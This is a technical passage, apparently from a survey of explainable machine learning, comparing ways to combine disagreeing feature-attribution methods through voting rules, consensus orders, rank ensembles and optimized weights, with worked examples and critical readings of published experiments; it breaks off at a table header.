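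Ranking also doesn't resolve a direct conflict. In the three-feature example, A ranks x3 above x1 and x2, which tie, and B ranks x1 and x2, also tied, above x3. If a feature earns one point for each feature ranked below it and half a point for each tie, A gives (0.5, 0.5, 2) and B gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), so every feature totals 2. The result no longer depends on normalisation, but it is a three-way tie.

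### Four voting rules

Suppose five methods rank three features, a, b and c. Three methods rank a first, b second and c third. The other two rank b first, c second and a third.

The Borda count gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Feature a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2, so the Borda order is b, a, c. Sorting by mean rank always gives the same order as Borda, and here the mean ranks are 1.6 for b, 1.8 for a and 2.6 for c.

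Borda puts b first, even though three of the five methods rank a ahead of b, because the other two rank a last, behind c. If we delete c from every list, a beats b by 3 points to 2. So the top feature in a Borda ranking can depend on a feature that no method ranks first.

The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ordering with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the methods' orderings, where the distance between two orderings is the number of feature pairs they put in opposite order. The order a, b, c matches three methods exactly and reverses two pairs for each of the other two, a total of 4. Borda's order, b, a, c, reverses one pair for every method, a total of 5. The other four orderings total between 6 and 11, so Kemeny–Young puts a first. Bhatt and colleagues describe this rule as finding the centre of the rankings under Kendall tau distance, just as the mean is the centre of the scores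 under squared distance. A drawback is the amount of computation, since three features have 6 possible orderings but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Exact solutions therefore need a clever search, and many applications use approximations instead.

The Schulze method starts from head-to-head contests between features. Here a beats b and c by 3 to 2 each, and b beats c by 5 to 0, so the order is a, b, c. Schulze is more useful when the contests form a cycle. Suppose three methods rank the features a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 5 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3, so every feature loses to another. Schulze compares chains of victories and scores each chain by its weakest victory. The chain from a to c through b has strength 5, while c's direct win over a has strength 4, so a ranks above c. The same comparison puts a above b and b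 above c.

Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher proposed reciprocal rank fusion for merging lists of search results. Each method gives a feature 1/(k + rank) points, where k is a constant, usually 60. In the five-method case, b ranks first when k = 60, with 0.0812 points to a's 0.0809. When k = 0, a ranks first with 3.67 points to b's 3.5, and the two tie at k = 1. A small k gives first places a lot of weight, and a large k makes the rule behave much like Borda.

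| Rule | Order in the five-method case |
|---|---|
| Borda count | b, a, c |
| Kemeny–Young | a, b, c |
| Schulze | a, b, c |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 60 | b, a, c |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 0 | a, b, c |

So the same five attributions can produce two different "most important features": a is the feature that most methods rank first, and b is the one that no method ranks low. A researcher should decide which of these criteria matters, and choose the rule that fits it, before looking at the results.

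The rules differ more when there are many features. Suppose three of four methods rank feature A first out of 75 and the fourth ranks it 60th, while an irrelevant feature B ranks 10th, 12th, 9th and 11th. Their mean ranks are 15.75 and 10.5, so Borda ranks B higher. A pairwise majority ranks A higher, because three of the four methods do. Reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60 also ranks A higher, but the scores are close, at 0.0575 for A and 0.0568 for B.

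### Keeping only what the methods agree on

A voting rule always produces a full ranking, however much the methods disagree, while an agreement set keeps only what all or most of them agree on. The simplest agreement set contains the features that appear in every method's top k. In the five-method case, the top-2 lists are {a, b} three times and {b, c} twice, so the intersection is b alone. The top-1 intersection is empty. In the credit-risk experiments described earlier, the intersection of SHAP and LIME would contain eight features at k = 10 but only one at k = 3.

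A looser version keeps any feature that appears in more than half of the lists. In the example this gives {a, b} for k = 2 and {a} for k = 1. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) applies the same threshold to explanations written by language models, splitting each explanation into separate claims about features and keeping the claims that more than half of the explanations support. Majority inclusion is less fragile than intersection because one bad method can't remove a feature that all the others include, but it also keeps features that a large minority of the methods leave out.

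Whether an agreement set or a merged ranking works better probably depends on the use. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which ranks rows of language-model weights instead of input features, found that removing the rows two methods both ranked lowest did less damage than removing the lowest rows in their Borda merge.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, keep comparisons between features instead of the features themselves. Their consensus is a partial order, an ordering in which some pairs can remain undecided. It ranks one feature above another only if every member of the pool does, and otherwise leaves the two incomparable. In the five-method case, all the methods put b above c, but they split 3 to 2 on a against b and on a against c. The consensus therefore contains one comparison, b above c, and a is incomparable to both. No feature ranks above a or b, so both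 are maximal and there is no single most important feature. For A and B in the three-feature example, the consensus contains no comparisons.

Majority vote would keep more comparisons than unanimity, but it could produce a cycle, as with the seven methods above, which unanimity can't. Under unanimity, adding a member can only delete comparisons, whereas with an average it can reverse their order.

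Laberge and colleagues used one attribution method at a time, rather than combining methods, and dealt with two other sources of disagreement. The first is sampling noise between reruns. They put a confidence interval around each feature's estimated score and counted one feature as more important than another only if the intervals did not overlap. The second is variation between models. They trained around a thousand neural networks on the same data, with different random starting points, and took the intersection of the networks' orderings.

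On a house-price dataset with 20 features, they used Integrated Gradients on 1,115 networks to explain the predicted price of the most expensive house in the test set. Of the 190 comparisons between features, 34 remained in the consensus. The size of the first floor ranked first in every network, even though its score varied more than any other feature's. The lack of a second floor ranked third by mean attribution, at −$17,324, but the consensus did not place it above any other feature. In a bike-rental example with SHAP and 988 networks, 4 of 21 comparisons remained. The average ranked very low humidity as the main reason for an unusually quiet morning, which is suspicious because dry weather normally makes people more inclined to cycle. The consensus did not rank humidity above or below any other feature.

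All the surviving comparisons also appeared in the averages, and Laberge and colleagues conclude that much of the rest of the average ranking is untrustworthy. That conclusion is a little strong because, as they acknowledge, one disagreeing network out of more than a thousand is enough to delete a comparison. A missing comparison may therefore only mean that one network was unusual. They excluded networks that did worse than a random forest, a standard model built from many decision trees, but they still had to assume that the rest were equally trustworthy.

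Much of this carries over to a pool of different attribution methods. The definition works for any set of orderings, comparisons still can't reverse as the pool grows, and undecided pairs still show where the methods disagree. The screening step is harder to transfer, because attribution methods have no equivalent of test-set accuracy for removing bad members. The confidence intervals remain useful, but they cover only a method's sampling noise, not differences in what the methods measure. The pool is also much smaller. On the house data, about 145 of a single network's comparisons disappeared as Laberge and colleagues added more networks, and it took up to 128 networks to bring the number of such comparisons below 30. Five or ten attribution methods can't provide that much filtering, and some of their agreement will be due to chance.

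A theoretical result also supports leaving some comparisons undecided. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the models, stable and complete at the same time. If two features are interchangeable, any fixed order of them contradicts half of the trained models, so the paper recommends reporting a tie, which gives up completeness. This result also concerns many models rather than many methods, but the remedy is the same.

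### When the methods disagree about the sign

Averaging signed scores can make a feature look irrelevant even when every method gives it a nonzero score. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that three methods score v, v and −2v, which average to zero.

Their alternative ranks the features by absolute value and averages the ranks with weights and a penalty:

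Rⱼ = (Σₗ wₗⱼ rₗⱼ / Σₗ wₗⱼ) × (1 + 0.15 nⱼ)

Here rₗⱼ is the rank that method l gives feature j, with 1 for the largest score, and nⱼ is the number of methods that disagree about the sign. A lower R means a more important feature. The weight wₗⱼ is the standard deviation of method l's scores divided by √(|āₗ| × |aₗⱼ|), where aₗⱼ is the method's score for feature j and āₗ is the method's average score. Ranks get more weight when their scores are closer to zero.

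Suppose the first two methods rank the feature third, the last ranks it first, and all three are otherwise on the same scale. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.71, and the weighted average rank is 2.48. The penalty for one dissenting method raises this by 15% to 2.85, so the feature stays close to third place instead of falling to the bottom of the list.

However, the output no longer has a sign. It shows that the feature matters but not the direction of its effect, which is what the methods disagree on.

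The weights also let one method's low score push a feature far down the combined ranking, even if the other methods rank it highly. If one method's score is a hundredth of the others', its rank gets ten times the weight. Vascotto and colleagues intend small scores to push a feature down, and that may be reasonable for their pool of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last of these passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The formula would work badly if the pool included occlusion, which gives x1 a score of exactly zero in the three-feature example and so makes the weight infinite.

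Vascotto and colleagues compared the rank ensemble with a plain average of scaled attributions on neural networks for eight tabular datasets. For each test input, they generated similar inputs, measured the rank correlation between the explanations, and called the input robust if both its own score and the score predicted from its neighbours were at least 0.80. The plain average produced more robust inputs on four datasets and the rank ensemble on three. On the eighth, neither produced any. On white wine, 56.5% of inputs were robust with the average and 7.5% with the ensemble, while on a dataset about ocean circulation the figures were 53.5% and 79.1%. They used the same threshold for both methods to keep the results comparable, but note that the ensemble often needs a lower one.

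They had no correct explanations to compare against, so they tested whether robustness predicted when three networks of different sizes would agree on the input's class. On the seven datasets where the test was possible, the ensemble scored 0.62 on average and the plain average scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The whole gap comes from one dataset, on bank marketing. Neither test shows whether the merged ranking describes the model correctly.

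In a follow-up, *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) returned to the arithmetic mean to combine explanations of three different types of model. They list the (v, v, −2v) case among the unsolved problems.

### Ten methods on image classifiers

The most direct comparison of the voting rules is by Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. Their starting point is that voting rules come with assumptions. One is that the methods err independently. The other is a noise model, under which a method is exponentially less likely to report a ranking π the further it is from the true ranking π*:

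P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

Here d is a distance between rankings and γ controls how fast the probability falls. If the methods err independently, we can multiply their probabilities, which gives exp(−γ Σⱼ d(πⱼ, π*)). The most likely true ranking is then the one with the smallest total distance to the methods' rankings. If d counts reversed pairs, that is the Kemeny–Young ranking. If d is the sum of squared differences in position, it is the Borda ranking. In the five-method case, the squared differences total 10 for b, a, c and 12 for a, b, c, so Borda picks b, a, c. Kemeny–Young picks a, b, c because it assumes a different kind of error.

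Xu and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on ImageNet and three sets of medical images. The methods were plain gradient saliency, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution (a close relative of Guided Backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, feature ablation (which, like occlusion, replaces features with a baseline), GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP. They averaged the scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the task was to identify the 20 most important patches.

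They ran each voting rule in two ways. The naive version merged all ten rankings. The filtered version merged only the top few, using the smallest number that satisfied the noise model according to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether data fit an assumed distribution. They then masked the top 20 patches with the dataset's average colour. Fidelity is how well the network still classifies the masked image, so lower is better. The paper defines consistency as the percentage of predictions that change after masking but also marks lower values as better, so the numbers are presumably the percentage that stay the same. The table shows the ResNet-18 results, with the naive score before each arrow and the filtered score after it.

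| | ImageNet fidelity | ImageNet consistency | DermaMNIST fidelity | DermaMNIST consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Schulze | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
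| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.57 |

On ImageNet, all four filtered combinations beat the best single method on fidelity, and no naive one did. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion photographs, the filtered versions won on both measures by modest margins. But on ImageNet consistency, where lower is better, the best single method scored 0.34, three filtered ensembles scored 0.37, and filtered Kemeny–Young scored 0.43, slightly worse than its naive version. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that filtered voting provides "reliable and robust improvements" is therefore too strong. The methods differed less in the researchers' other tests. When they masked everything except the top patches, almost every ImageNet explanation scored 0.61 or 0.62. When they added Gaussian noise to the images, fidelity fell by 0.172 for the best single method and by 0.168 to 0.174 for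 the filtered ensembles.

The gains may not come from the voting rules. Xu and colleagues filtered the pool of methods for each voting rule but ran the simple average only on all ten, so averaging the filtered methods' scores might have done just as well. They also don't specify how they ordered the explanations to choose the top ones. If they ordered them by quality, some of the gain would come from dropping weak methods, as when Rieger and Hansen averaged only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

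The test of the noise model is circular too. Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues use the ensemble's own ranking in place of π* and check whether the distances from it look exponential. Methods that share an error will cluster around the wrong ranking, and they can pass this test as easily as methods clustered around the right one. The test measures how tightly and regularly the methods agree, which is evidence of accuracy only if they do not share errors.

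Xu and colleagues argue that a lack of independence matters little in practice. They trained networks on separate parts of a dataset, combined the explanations and found no meaningful difference from networks trained on the same data. The experiment varied how independent the networks were. Ten methods applied to one network share that network, and often its gradients, so the experiment doesn't show that the methods' errors are independent enough for voting.

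### Tests where the right features are known

In *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023) got around the missing ground truth by creating four synthetic datasets from known rules. In one, the class depends on whether F2 × F3 / F9 is less than F17. In another, the output is F19⁴ − F21³ + F24² − F26. The datasets had 20 to 75 features, of which only three or four mattered, and the rest were random noise.

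They trained five types of model on each dataset and explained them with LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals (the changes to an input that would change the prediction) and two measures of feature importance over a whole dataset. They then compared six ways of combining the results by checking whether the relevant features appeared in the top five. These combinations pooled explanations across all samples, so they describe each model's general behaviour instead of a single prediction.

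Mean rank, which gives the same order as a Borda count, identified the relevant features in only 2 of 20 tests. Voting by how often each feature appears in the top N did better but was still unreliable. The arithmetic mean was close to perfect. The harmonic mean always failed and the geometric mean nearly always did, because neither handles zeros or negative scores properly.

The noise features are probably the main reason ranks did so badly here, even though Borda beat the simple average on images. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, gives many of them a score of exactly zero. Their order then depends on the sorting algorithm, so an arbitrary rank between 5th and 75th goes into the mean. When scores are averaged instead, the zeros do no harm. Giving tied features the same rank would remove the arbitrariness, but a relevant feature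 that one method misses would still drop a long way, as in the four-method example above. The problem is smaller for images because patches seldom tie at zero.

The sixth combination, the researchers' own, rescales each attribution to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a factor for the model's accuracy, and gives more weight to samples that the model classifies confidently. It did slightly better than the arithmetic mean. The researchers credit the accuracy factor with finding all four features for a poorly trained model on the fourth dataset. But within one model that factor multiplies every feature's score by the same number, so it can't change the order of the features. The gain must come from the rescaling or the sample weights.

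Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) refined this function in *WISCA* (Weighted Scaled Consensus Attributions) and tested it on six datasets and six types of model. WISCA drops the accuracy factor. In classification, it multiplies each sample's rescaled scores by 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and 0 when p is 0.5. In regression, WISCA gives less weight to samples with larger prediction errors. A new metric, the hit rate, gives a relevant feature 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then divides the total by the maximum possible.

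WISCA found all the expected features on four of the six datasets and was the best combination method on another. Top-N voting matched WISCA on the two binary classification datasets and narrowly beat it on one with several classes, but did worse on the three datasets where the k-nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the most similar training examples, had trained poorly. Mean rank was accurate in only a few cases.

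WISCA's rankings were most similar to those of whichever single method had the highest hit rate, usually random-forest importance or permutation importance. So it roughly matched the best method without anyone having to identify that method in advance. That is useful, but it doesn't show that combining methods recovers anything the best one misses. The task was also fairly easy, since sorting the features by the coefficients of a linear model did about as well on most of the datasets.

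A larger problem with using these tests to judge attributions is that the known rule generated the data, but the model may have learned something else. In the 2023 study, the k-nearest-neighbours model had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.595 on the second dataset (0.5 is chance), so a faithful explanation of it might well not list the three features in the rule. Random-forest importance makes this worse. For a neural network, it presumably comes from a separate forest trained on the same data, which can recover the rule without examining the network. A consensus that relies on it will score well for describing the data rather than the network.

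In one of WISCA's tests on real data, which used a cervical cancer dataset, the combined explanations for two of the models gave high importance to the patient's identification number. An ID number has no medical meaning, and the hit rate would count it as noise. But if those models did rely on it, the explanations were faithful, and anyone checking the models would want to know about that reliance.

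## Can the weights be chosen to make the combination more faithful?

The simple average and the standard voting rules give every method the same influence, so one poor method can spoil the result. Giving better methods more weight should help, but this requires deciding which methods are better without knowing the correct attribution. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues choose the weights that do best on a test that doesn't need the correct attribution, such as infidelity. They fit new weights for every input, so one photograph's explanation might be mostly SmoothGrad and the next photograph's mostly Grad-CAM.

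### From a test to a set of weights

The procedure works for any test of this form:

Q(φ) = E[ ‖Gφ − h‖² ]

Applying G to the attribution φ gives a prediction, h is the target it should match, and E averages over random draws. For infidelity, the prediction is I·φ and the target is f(x) − f(x − I), the drop in output after the perturbation I. Average sensitivity also fits this form if we square the distances. The prediction is then the attribution itself, and the target is the attribution for a slightly noisy copy of the input. Lower is better for both metrics.

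The combination is a weighted sum, φ_w = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ, whose weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Each feature's combined score therefore lies between the lowest and highest scores the methods gave it.

Let eⱼ = Gφⱼ − h be method j's error on one question. Because the weights add up to one, the combination's error on that question is just Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ. Squaring this and averaging over the questions gives

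Q(φ_w) = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖMⱼₖ, where Mⱼₖ = E[eⱼ·eₖ]

The diagonal entry Mⱼⱼ is method j's own score on the test. The entry Mⱼₖ measures how much methods j and k err together. It is positive if they tend to overshoot on the same questions and negative if one tends to overshoot where the other undershoots. Finding the best weights is now a quadratic program, meaning the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. This function is bowl-shaped, so standard software can find its lowest point without getting stuck at a higher one.

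The quadratic program differs from weighting each method by its own score because it also uses the off-diagonal entries of M. If a pool contains the same method twice, weighting by score doubles that method's influence, whereas the quadratic program gives the two copies together only the weight one copy would have received. With two methods, some blend beats both of them exactly when M₁₂ is smaller than both M₁₁ and M₂₂.

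One program can also cover several tests, because their M matrices can be added. Decker and colleagues use three sets of weights, which we will call the faithfulness weights (fitted to infidelity), the stability weights (fitted to average sensitivity) and the joint weights (fitted to both, after scaling the two matrices to a comparable size).

### The weights in the three-feature example

In one example, the raw scores are A = (0, 0, 0.4) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), and the test removes x1 alone, x2 alone, or both, equally often.

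| Removed | True drop | A predicts | B predicts | Best blend predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

A is wrong only about the pair and B only about the single removals, so they never err on the same question and M_AB is 0. With weight w on B, the error is (1 − w)²/3 + w²/6, which is lowest at w = 2/3. That weight gives a blend of (0.333, 0.333, 0.4) and an error of 0.111. The simple average (w = 1/2) has an error of 0.125, so most of the gain in this case comes from blending, not from tuning the weight.

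No other attribution could do better on this test either. For any scores a and b for x1 and x2, the error is (a² + b² + (1 − a − b)²)/3, which is lowest when both scores are 1/3. Yet the blend is wrong about all three removals. It predicts a drop of 1/3 when either feature is removed alone, where the true drop is 0, and a drop of 2/3 when both are removed, where the true drop is 1. One number per feature can't represent the fact that removing either feature alone has no effect but removing both does.

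The best weight on B depends on how often the tests remove x1 and x2 together. If a fraction p of the tests remove the pair and the rest remove x1 or x2 alone, the best weight is 4p/(1 + 3p). This is 0 (A alone) if no test removes the pair, 1/2 (the simple average) if one test in five does, and 1 (B alone) if every test does. The model and the input are the same in every case, so the best weight does not show which attribution is more accurate in general.

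### What the two theorems guarantee

The improvement theorem parallels the error decomposition behind the simple average, with unequal weights and with the methods' answers to the test in place of their scores:

Q(φ_w) = Σⱼ wⱼQ(φⱼ) − E[ Σⱼ wⱼ‖G(φⱼ − φ_w)‖² ]

In the example, the weighted mean of the two errors is (1/3 × 0.333) + (2/3 × 0.167) = 0.222. The spread of the methods' predictions around the blend's is 0.111, and subtracting it leaves an error of 0.111 for the blend. The theorem still compares the blend with the weighted mean of its members, not with the best one. But optimised weights, unlike equal weights, are guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single method on the questions used for fitting, because the program can put all the weight on one method.

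The theorem's proof assumes that the right answer h is the same for every method. This is true of infidelity but not of sensitivity, where each method is compared with its own attribution for the noisy input. Suppose two methods return different attributions, but neither attribution changes when noise is added to the input. Both methods have zero sensitivity, yet the formula as printed would give their blend negative sensitivity. The formula works for sensitivity if the last term measures how much the methods' changes differ instead of how much their attributions differ, so the practical conclusion still holds.

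The paper's appendix wrongly extends the family to randomisation checks, which measure how much scrambling the model's parameters changes an attribution. More change is better, so the measure has a minus sign in front, which makes it concave instead of convex. A blend then scores no better than the weighted mean of its members' scores, and usually worse.

The second theorem concerns sampling. The software estimates M from a limited number m of random questions, so the fitted weights differ somewhat from the ideal ones. For k methods, the theorem bounds the resulting loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

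C × √(4 log(16k/δ) / m)

The loss shrinks with the square root of m and barely grows with the number of methods, but the constant C is at least five times the largest squared error that any method can make on a question. With seven methods, 50 questions and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.79, so the bound is almost four times that largest possible error. A blend's error can never exceed the largest possible error, so the bound is uninformative below about 770 questions. Decker and colleagues use 50, and the evidence that this is enough comes from their experiments.

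### Results on ImageNet

For each of 500 random ImageNet photographs, Decker and colleagues fitted the weights on 50 random perturbations and scored the result on 200 new perturbations. For infidelity, each perturbation replaced a randomly chosen 20% of the image with a blurred version. The pool contained Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM. DeiT and Swin are transformers, unlike the three convolutional networks.

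| Infidelity (lower is better) | DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) |
| Simple average | 2.661 | 2.928 | 0.479 | 0.449 | 0.377 |
| Stability weights | 2.678 | 2.956 | 0.483 | 0.407 | 0.366 |
| Joint weights | 2.514 | 2.729 | 0.467 | 0.339 | 0.341 |
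| Faithfulness weights | 2.390 | 2.595 | 0.443 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The simple average is less faithful than the best single method on all five networks. The difference is too small to matter on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but on DeiT the average's infidelity is 17% higher. The average also does worse on all four extra datasets in the appendix, which are small photographs (CIFAR10) and three sets of medical images. Rieger and Hansen's average usually beat its best member on a deletion test, so whether a simple average does better depends on the methods being averaged and the test used.

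The faithfulness weights beat the best single method on every network, by 7% to 13%, and on all four extra datasets, by 6% to 12%. They were tested on perturbations not used to fit them, so this is good evidence that 50 samples are enough to fit the weights. The resulting explanations may still not be accurate in absolute terms. Faithfulness correlation, which measures how closely the sum of the removed pixels' scores tracks the drop in output, is only 0.48 on ResNet18 and 0.28 on Swin with these weights.

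The preprocessing may be one reason for the low correlations. Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the largest, so all scores lie between 0 and 1. Because the weights can't be negative either, the combination can never predict that removing part of an image will raise the output, even when every method in the pool originally gave that part a negative score.

### Stability and faithfulness pull the weights apart

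For the stability experiments, Decker and colleagues used a different pool of seven gradient methods. One of them, VarGrad, scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. They left Guided Backpropagation out of the pool for MLP-Mixer because it only suits networks built from rectifiers. The table shows average sensitivity.

| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | VGG16 | AlexNet | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | MLP-Mixer |
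|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.430 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.483 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.554 (VarGrad) |
| Simple average | 0.596 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.586 | 0.663 |
| Faithfulness weights | 0.644 | 0.535 | 0.471 | 0.792 | 0.696 |
| Joint weights | 0.456 | 0.364 | 0.427 | 0.536 | 0.483 |
| Stability weights | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.473 |

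Optimising the weights for either faithfulness or stability worsens the other. The faithfulness weights are 15% to 57% more sensitive than the stability weights, and on four of the five networks they are less stable than the simple average. The stability weights have 9% to 21% higher infidelity than the faithfulness weights, and on the three convolutional networks they are slightly less faithful than the simple average. The joint weights, however, come within 1% to 5% of the best infidelity and 2% to 8% of the best sensitivity, so they are a sensible default for somebody who wants both. They do not always beat the best single method. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, their infidelity was 11.80, compared with 11.60 for plain gradient saliency.

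Optimising the weights for stability also takes longer. With seven explanations to combine, fitting the faithfulness weights took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image, because each sample needs only one more run of the network. Fitting the stability weights took 7.5 to 37 seconds, because it requires running every method again on every noisy copy of the image.

Adding more methods helps only up to a point. In a test on 100 images, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three and levelled off at 2.43 with five. Mixing gradient methods with ones that alter the input (LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation) gave an infidelity of 2.76, compared with 2.82 for the gradient methods alone and 2.92 for the others. The mixed pool was twice as large, so its variety does not account for all of that small gain.

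### How much the weights vary

The fitted weights differ greatly from image to image. In Decker and colleagues' plots of the joint weights, most methods' weights cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across the 500 photographs, and the methods that do best differ between networks. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method can explain every prediction.

One of their experiments suggests that the variation is meaningful. They combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image into segments and how strongly they forced small scores to zero. The versions that kept few segments got significantly more weight when the object filled less than 20% of the image than when it filled more than 60%, which makes sense because a small object should need fewer segments to explain.

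Some of the variation may be noise. If we fit the weight in the three-feature example on 50 random removals, about 17 of them will remove the pair, but anything from 10 to 23 would be unsurprising. Across that range, the fitted weight on B would vary from 0.50 to 0.77, while the true error would vary only from 0.111 to 0.125. When very different weights do about equally well, we shouldn't interpret a method's large weight as a finding about the image. Refitting the weights for the same photograph on another 50 perturbations would show how much of the spread is noise, but Decker and colleagues report no such test.

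### Earlier weights for low sensitivity and low complexity

Four years earlier, Bhatt and colleagues had proposed choosing weights to minimise average sensitivity. They considered two methods and a single weight w for a whole dataset. By the triangle inequality, the blend's sensitivity is at most wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the methods' sensitivities. They concluded that the best choice puts all the weight on one method.

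This is true of the bound, which is a straight line in w and so is lowest at one end, but sensitivity itself can be lowest in between. Suppose that a little noise raises a feature's score by 1 under one method and lowers it by 1 under the other. An equal blend doesn't change, so its sensitivity is zero, while each method alone has a sensitivity of 1. In the ImageNet results for MobileNetV2, an equal blend of all seven methods also had a lower average sensitivity (0.586) than the best single method (0.747). Bhatt and colleagues' broader conclusion, that the best blend is at most as sensitive as the less sensitive method, is correct.

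They also combined methods to lower complexity, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the score and rises as the score spreads over more features. Besides the step-by-step search between the attributions and their average, they propose region shrinking, which finds the least complex point on the line between each pair of attributions, replaces the originals with those points and repeats. On one image of a handwritten 4, DeepLIFT had the lowest entropy of any single method, at 3.688. The step-by-step search reached 3.575 and region shrinking reached 3.208. DeepLIFT's entropy is equivalent to spreading the score evenly over about 40 pixels, and region shrinking's to about 25.

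Region shrinking can only produce a blend with lower entropy than both methods by cancelling scores. If the methods agree on every feature's sign, any blend has at least as much entropy as the simpler method. If they disagree, a blend can remove a feature altogether. For example, the midpoint of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) is (0, 0.5), which has zero entropy but gives no score to a feature that accounts for half of the total absolute score under both methods. Minimising complexity would also always choose A over B in the three-feature example, whichever removals one cares about. Bhatt and colleagues offer no weights for faithfulness, which they consider hard to aggregate.

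### Weighting by agreement or robustness

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, weight each method by how well it agrees with the others. They convert the scores to ranks, measure the agreement between every pair of methods, and use a method's average agreement as its weight. Agreement can be top-k overlap or a measure they call case alignment. For case alignment, they find the inputs whose explanations under one method most resemble that of the input in question, and check whether those inputs' explanations are also similar under the other method. (In the formula as printed, the weights cancel out, but the results differ from the plain average's, so their software presumably follows the description in the text.)

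Weighting methods by agreement amplifies whichever attribution most of the pool returns. Suppose occlusion and gradient times input return attribution A, Integrated Gradients returns B, and we measure agreement by top-1 overlap. Counting each method's agreement with itself, as the formula does, the first two methods get a weight of 0.4 each and Integrated Gradients gets 0.2. A's share of the combination rises from 67% under a plain average to 80%. If we replace occlusion with Shapley values, which also return B, then B gets 80%.

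Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations by using them as feature weights in a k-nearest-neighbours model on eight datasets. With case alignment, the combined explanations matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight. Compared with using no feature weights, they did better on two datasets, the same on three and worse on three. The test measures whether the highlighted features are useful for prediction, not whether the explained network relies on them.

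Pirie's 2025 paper, *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, weights methods by robustness instead of agreement. To measure robustness, it moves step by step from the input towards another real example of the same class that lies near the boundary with a different class. It gives more weight to methods whose explanations change at a similar pace to the input. The paper compares the infidelity of the most robust method alone, the mean, the median and the robustness-weighted average. The weighted average and the plain mean consistently did best, but the paper gives no figures and reports that the two performed similarly when the methods were equally robust. Stability alone doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and there is little evidence yet that the robustness weights improve it.

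### Weighting by several criteria at once

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, score LIME, SHAP and Anchor on complexity, faithfulness and stability, then combine the three scores into one weight per method. Anchor explains a prediction with a rule that is enough to guarantee it, and the researchers convert this rule into feature scores. They tried eight weighting schemes from decision analysis and report results for the best two, TOPSIS and EDAS, which performed similarly. TOPSIS compares each method with two imaginary ones, an ideal method with the best score on every criterion and a worst method with the worst score on every criterion. A method's weight is its distance from the worst, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the ideal. EDAS instead uses each method's distance from the average. The researchers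 then give each feature 1/rank² points from each method, multiplied by the method's weight.

They say they only want the combination to avoid the worst score on any criterion. They tested it on random forests for five datasets, using ten predictions from each of four datasets and five from the other. The table shows each explanation's average faithfulness rank among the four, where 1 is best.

| Average faithfulness rank | German credit | Taiwan credit | PAKDD2010 credit | Breast cancer | Student depression |
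|---|---|---|---|---|---|
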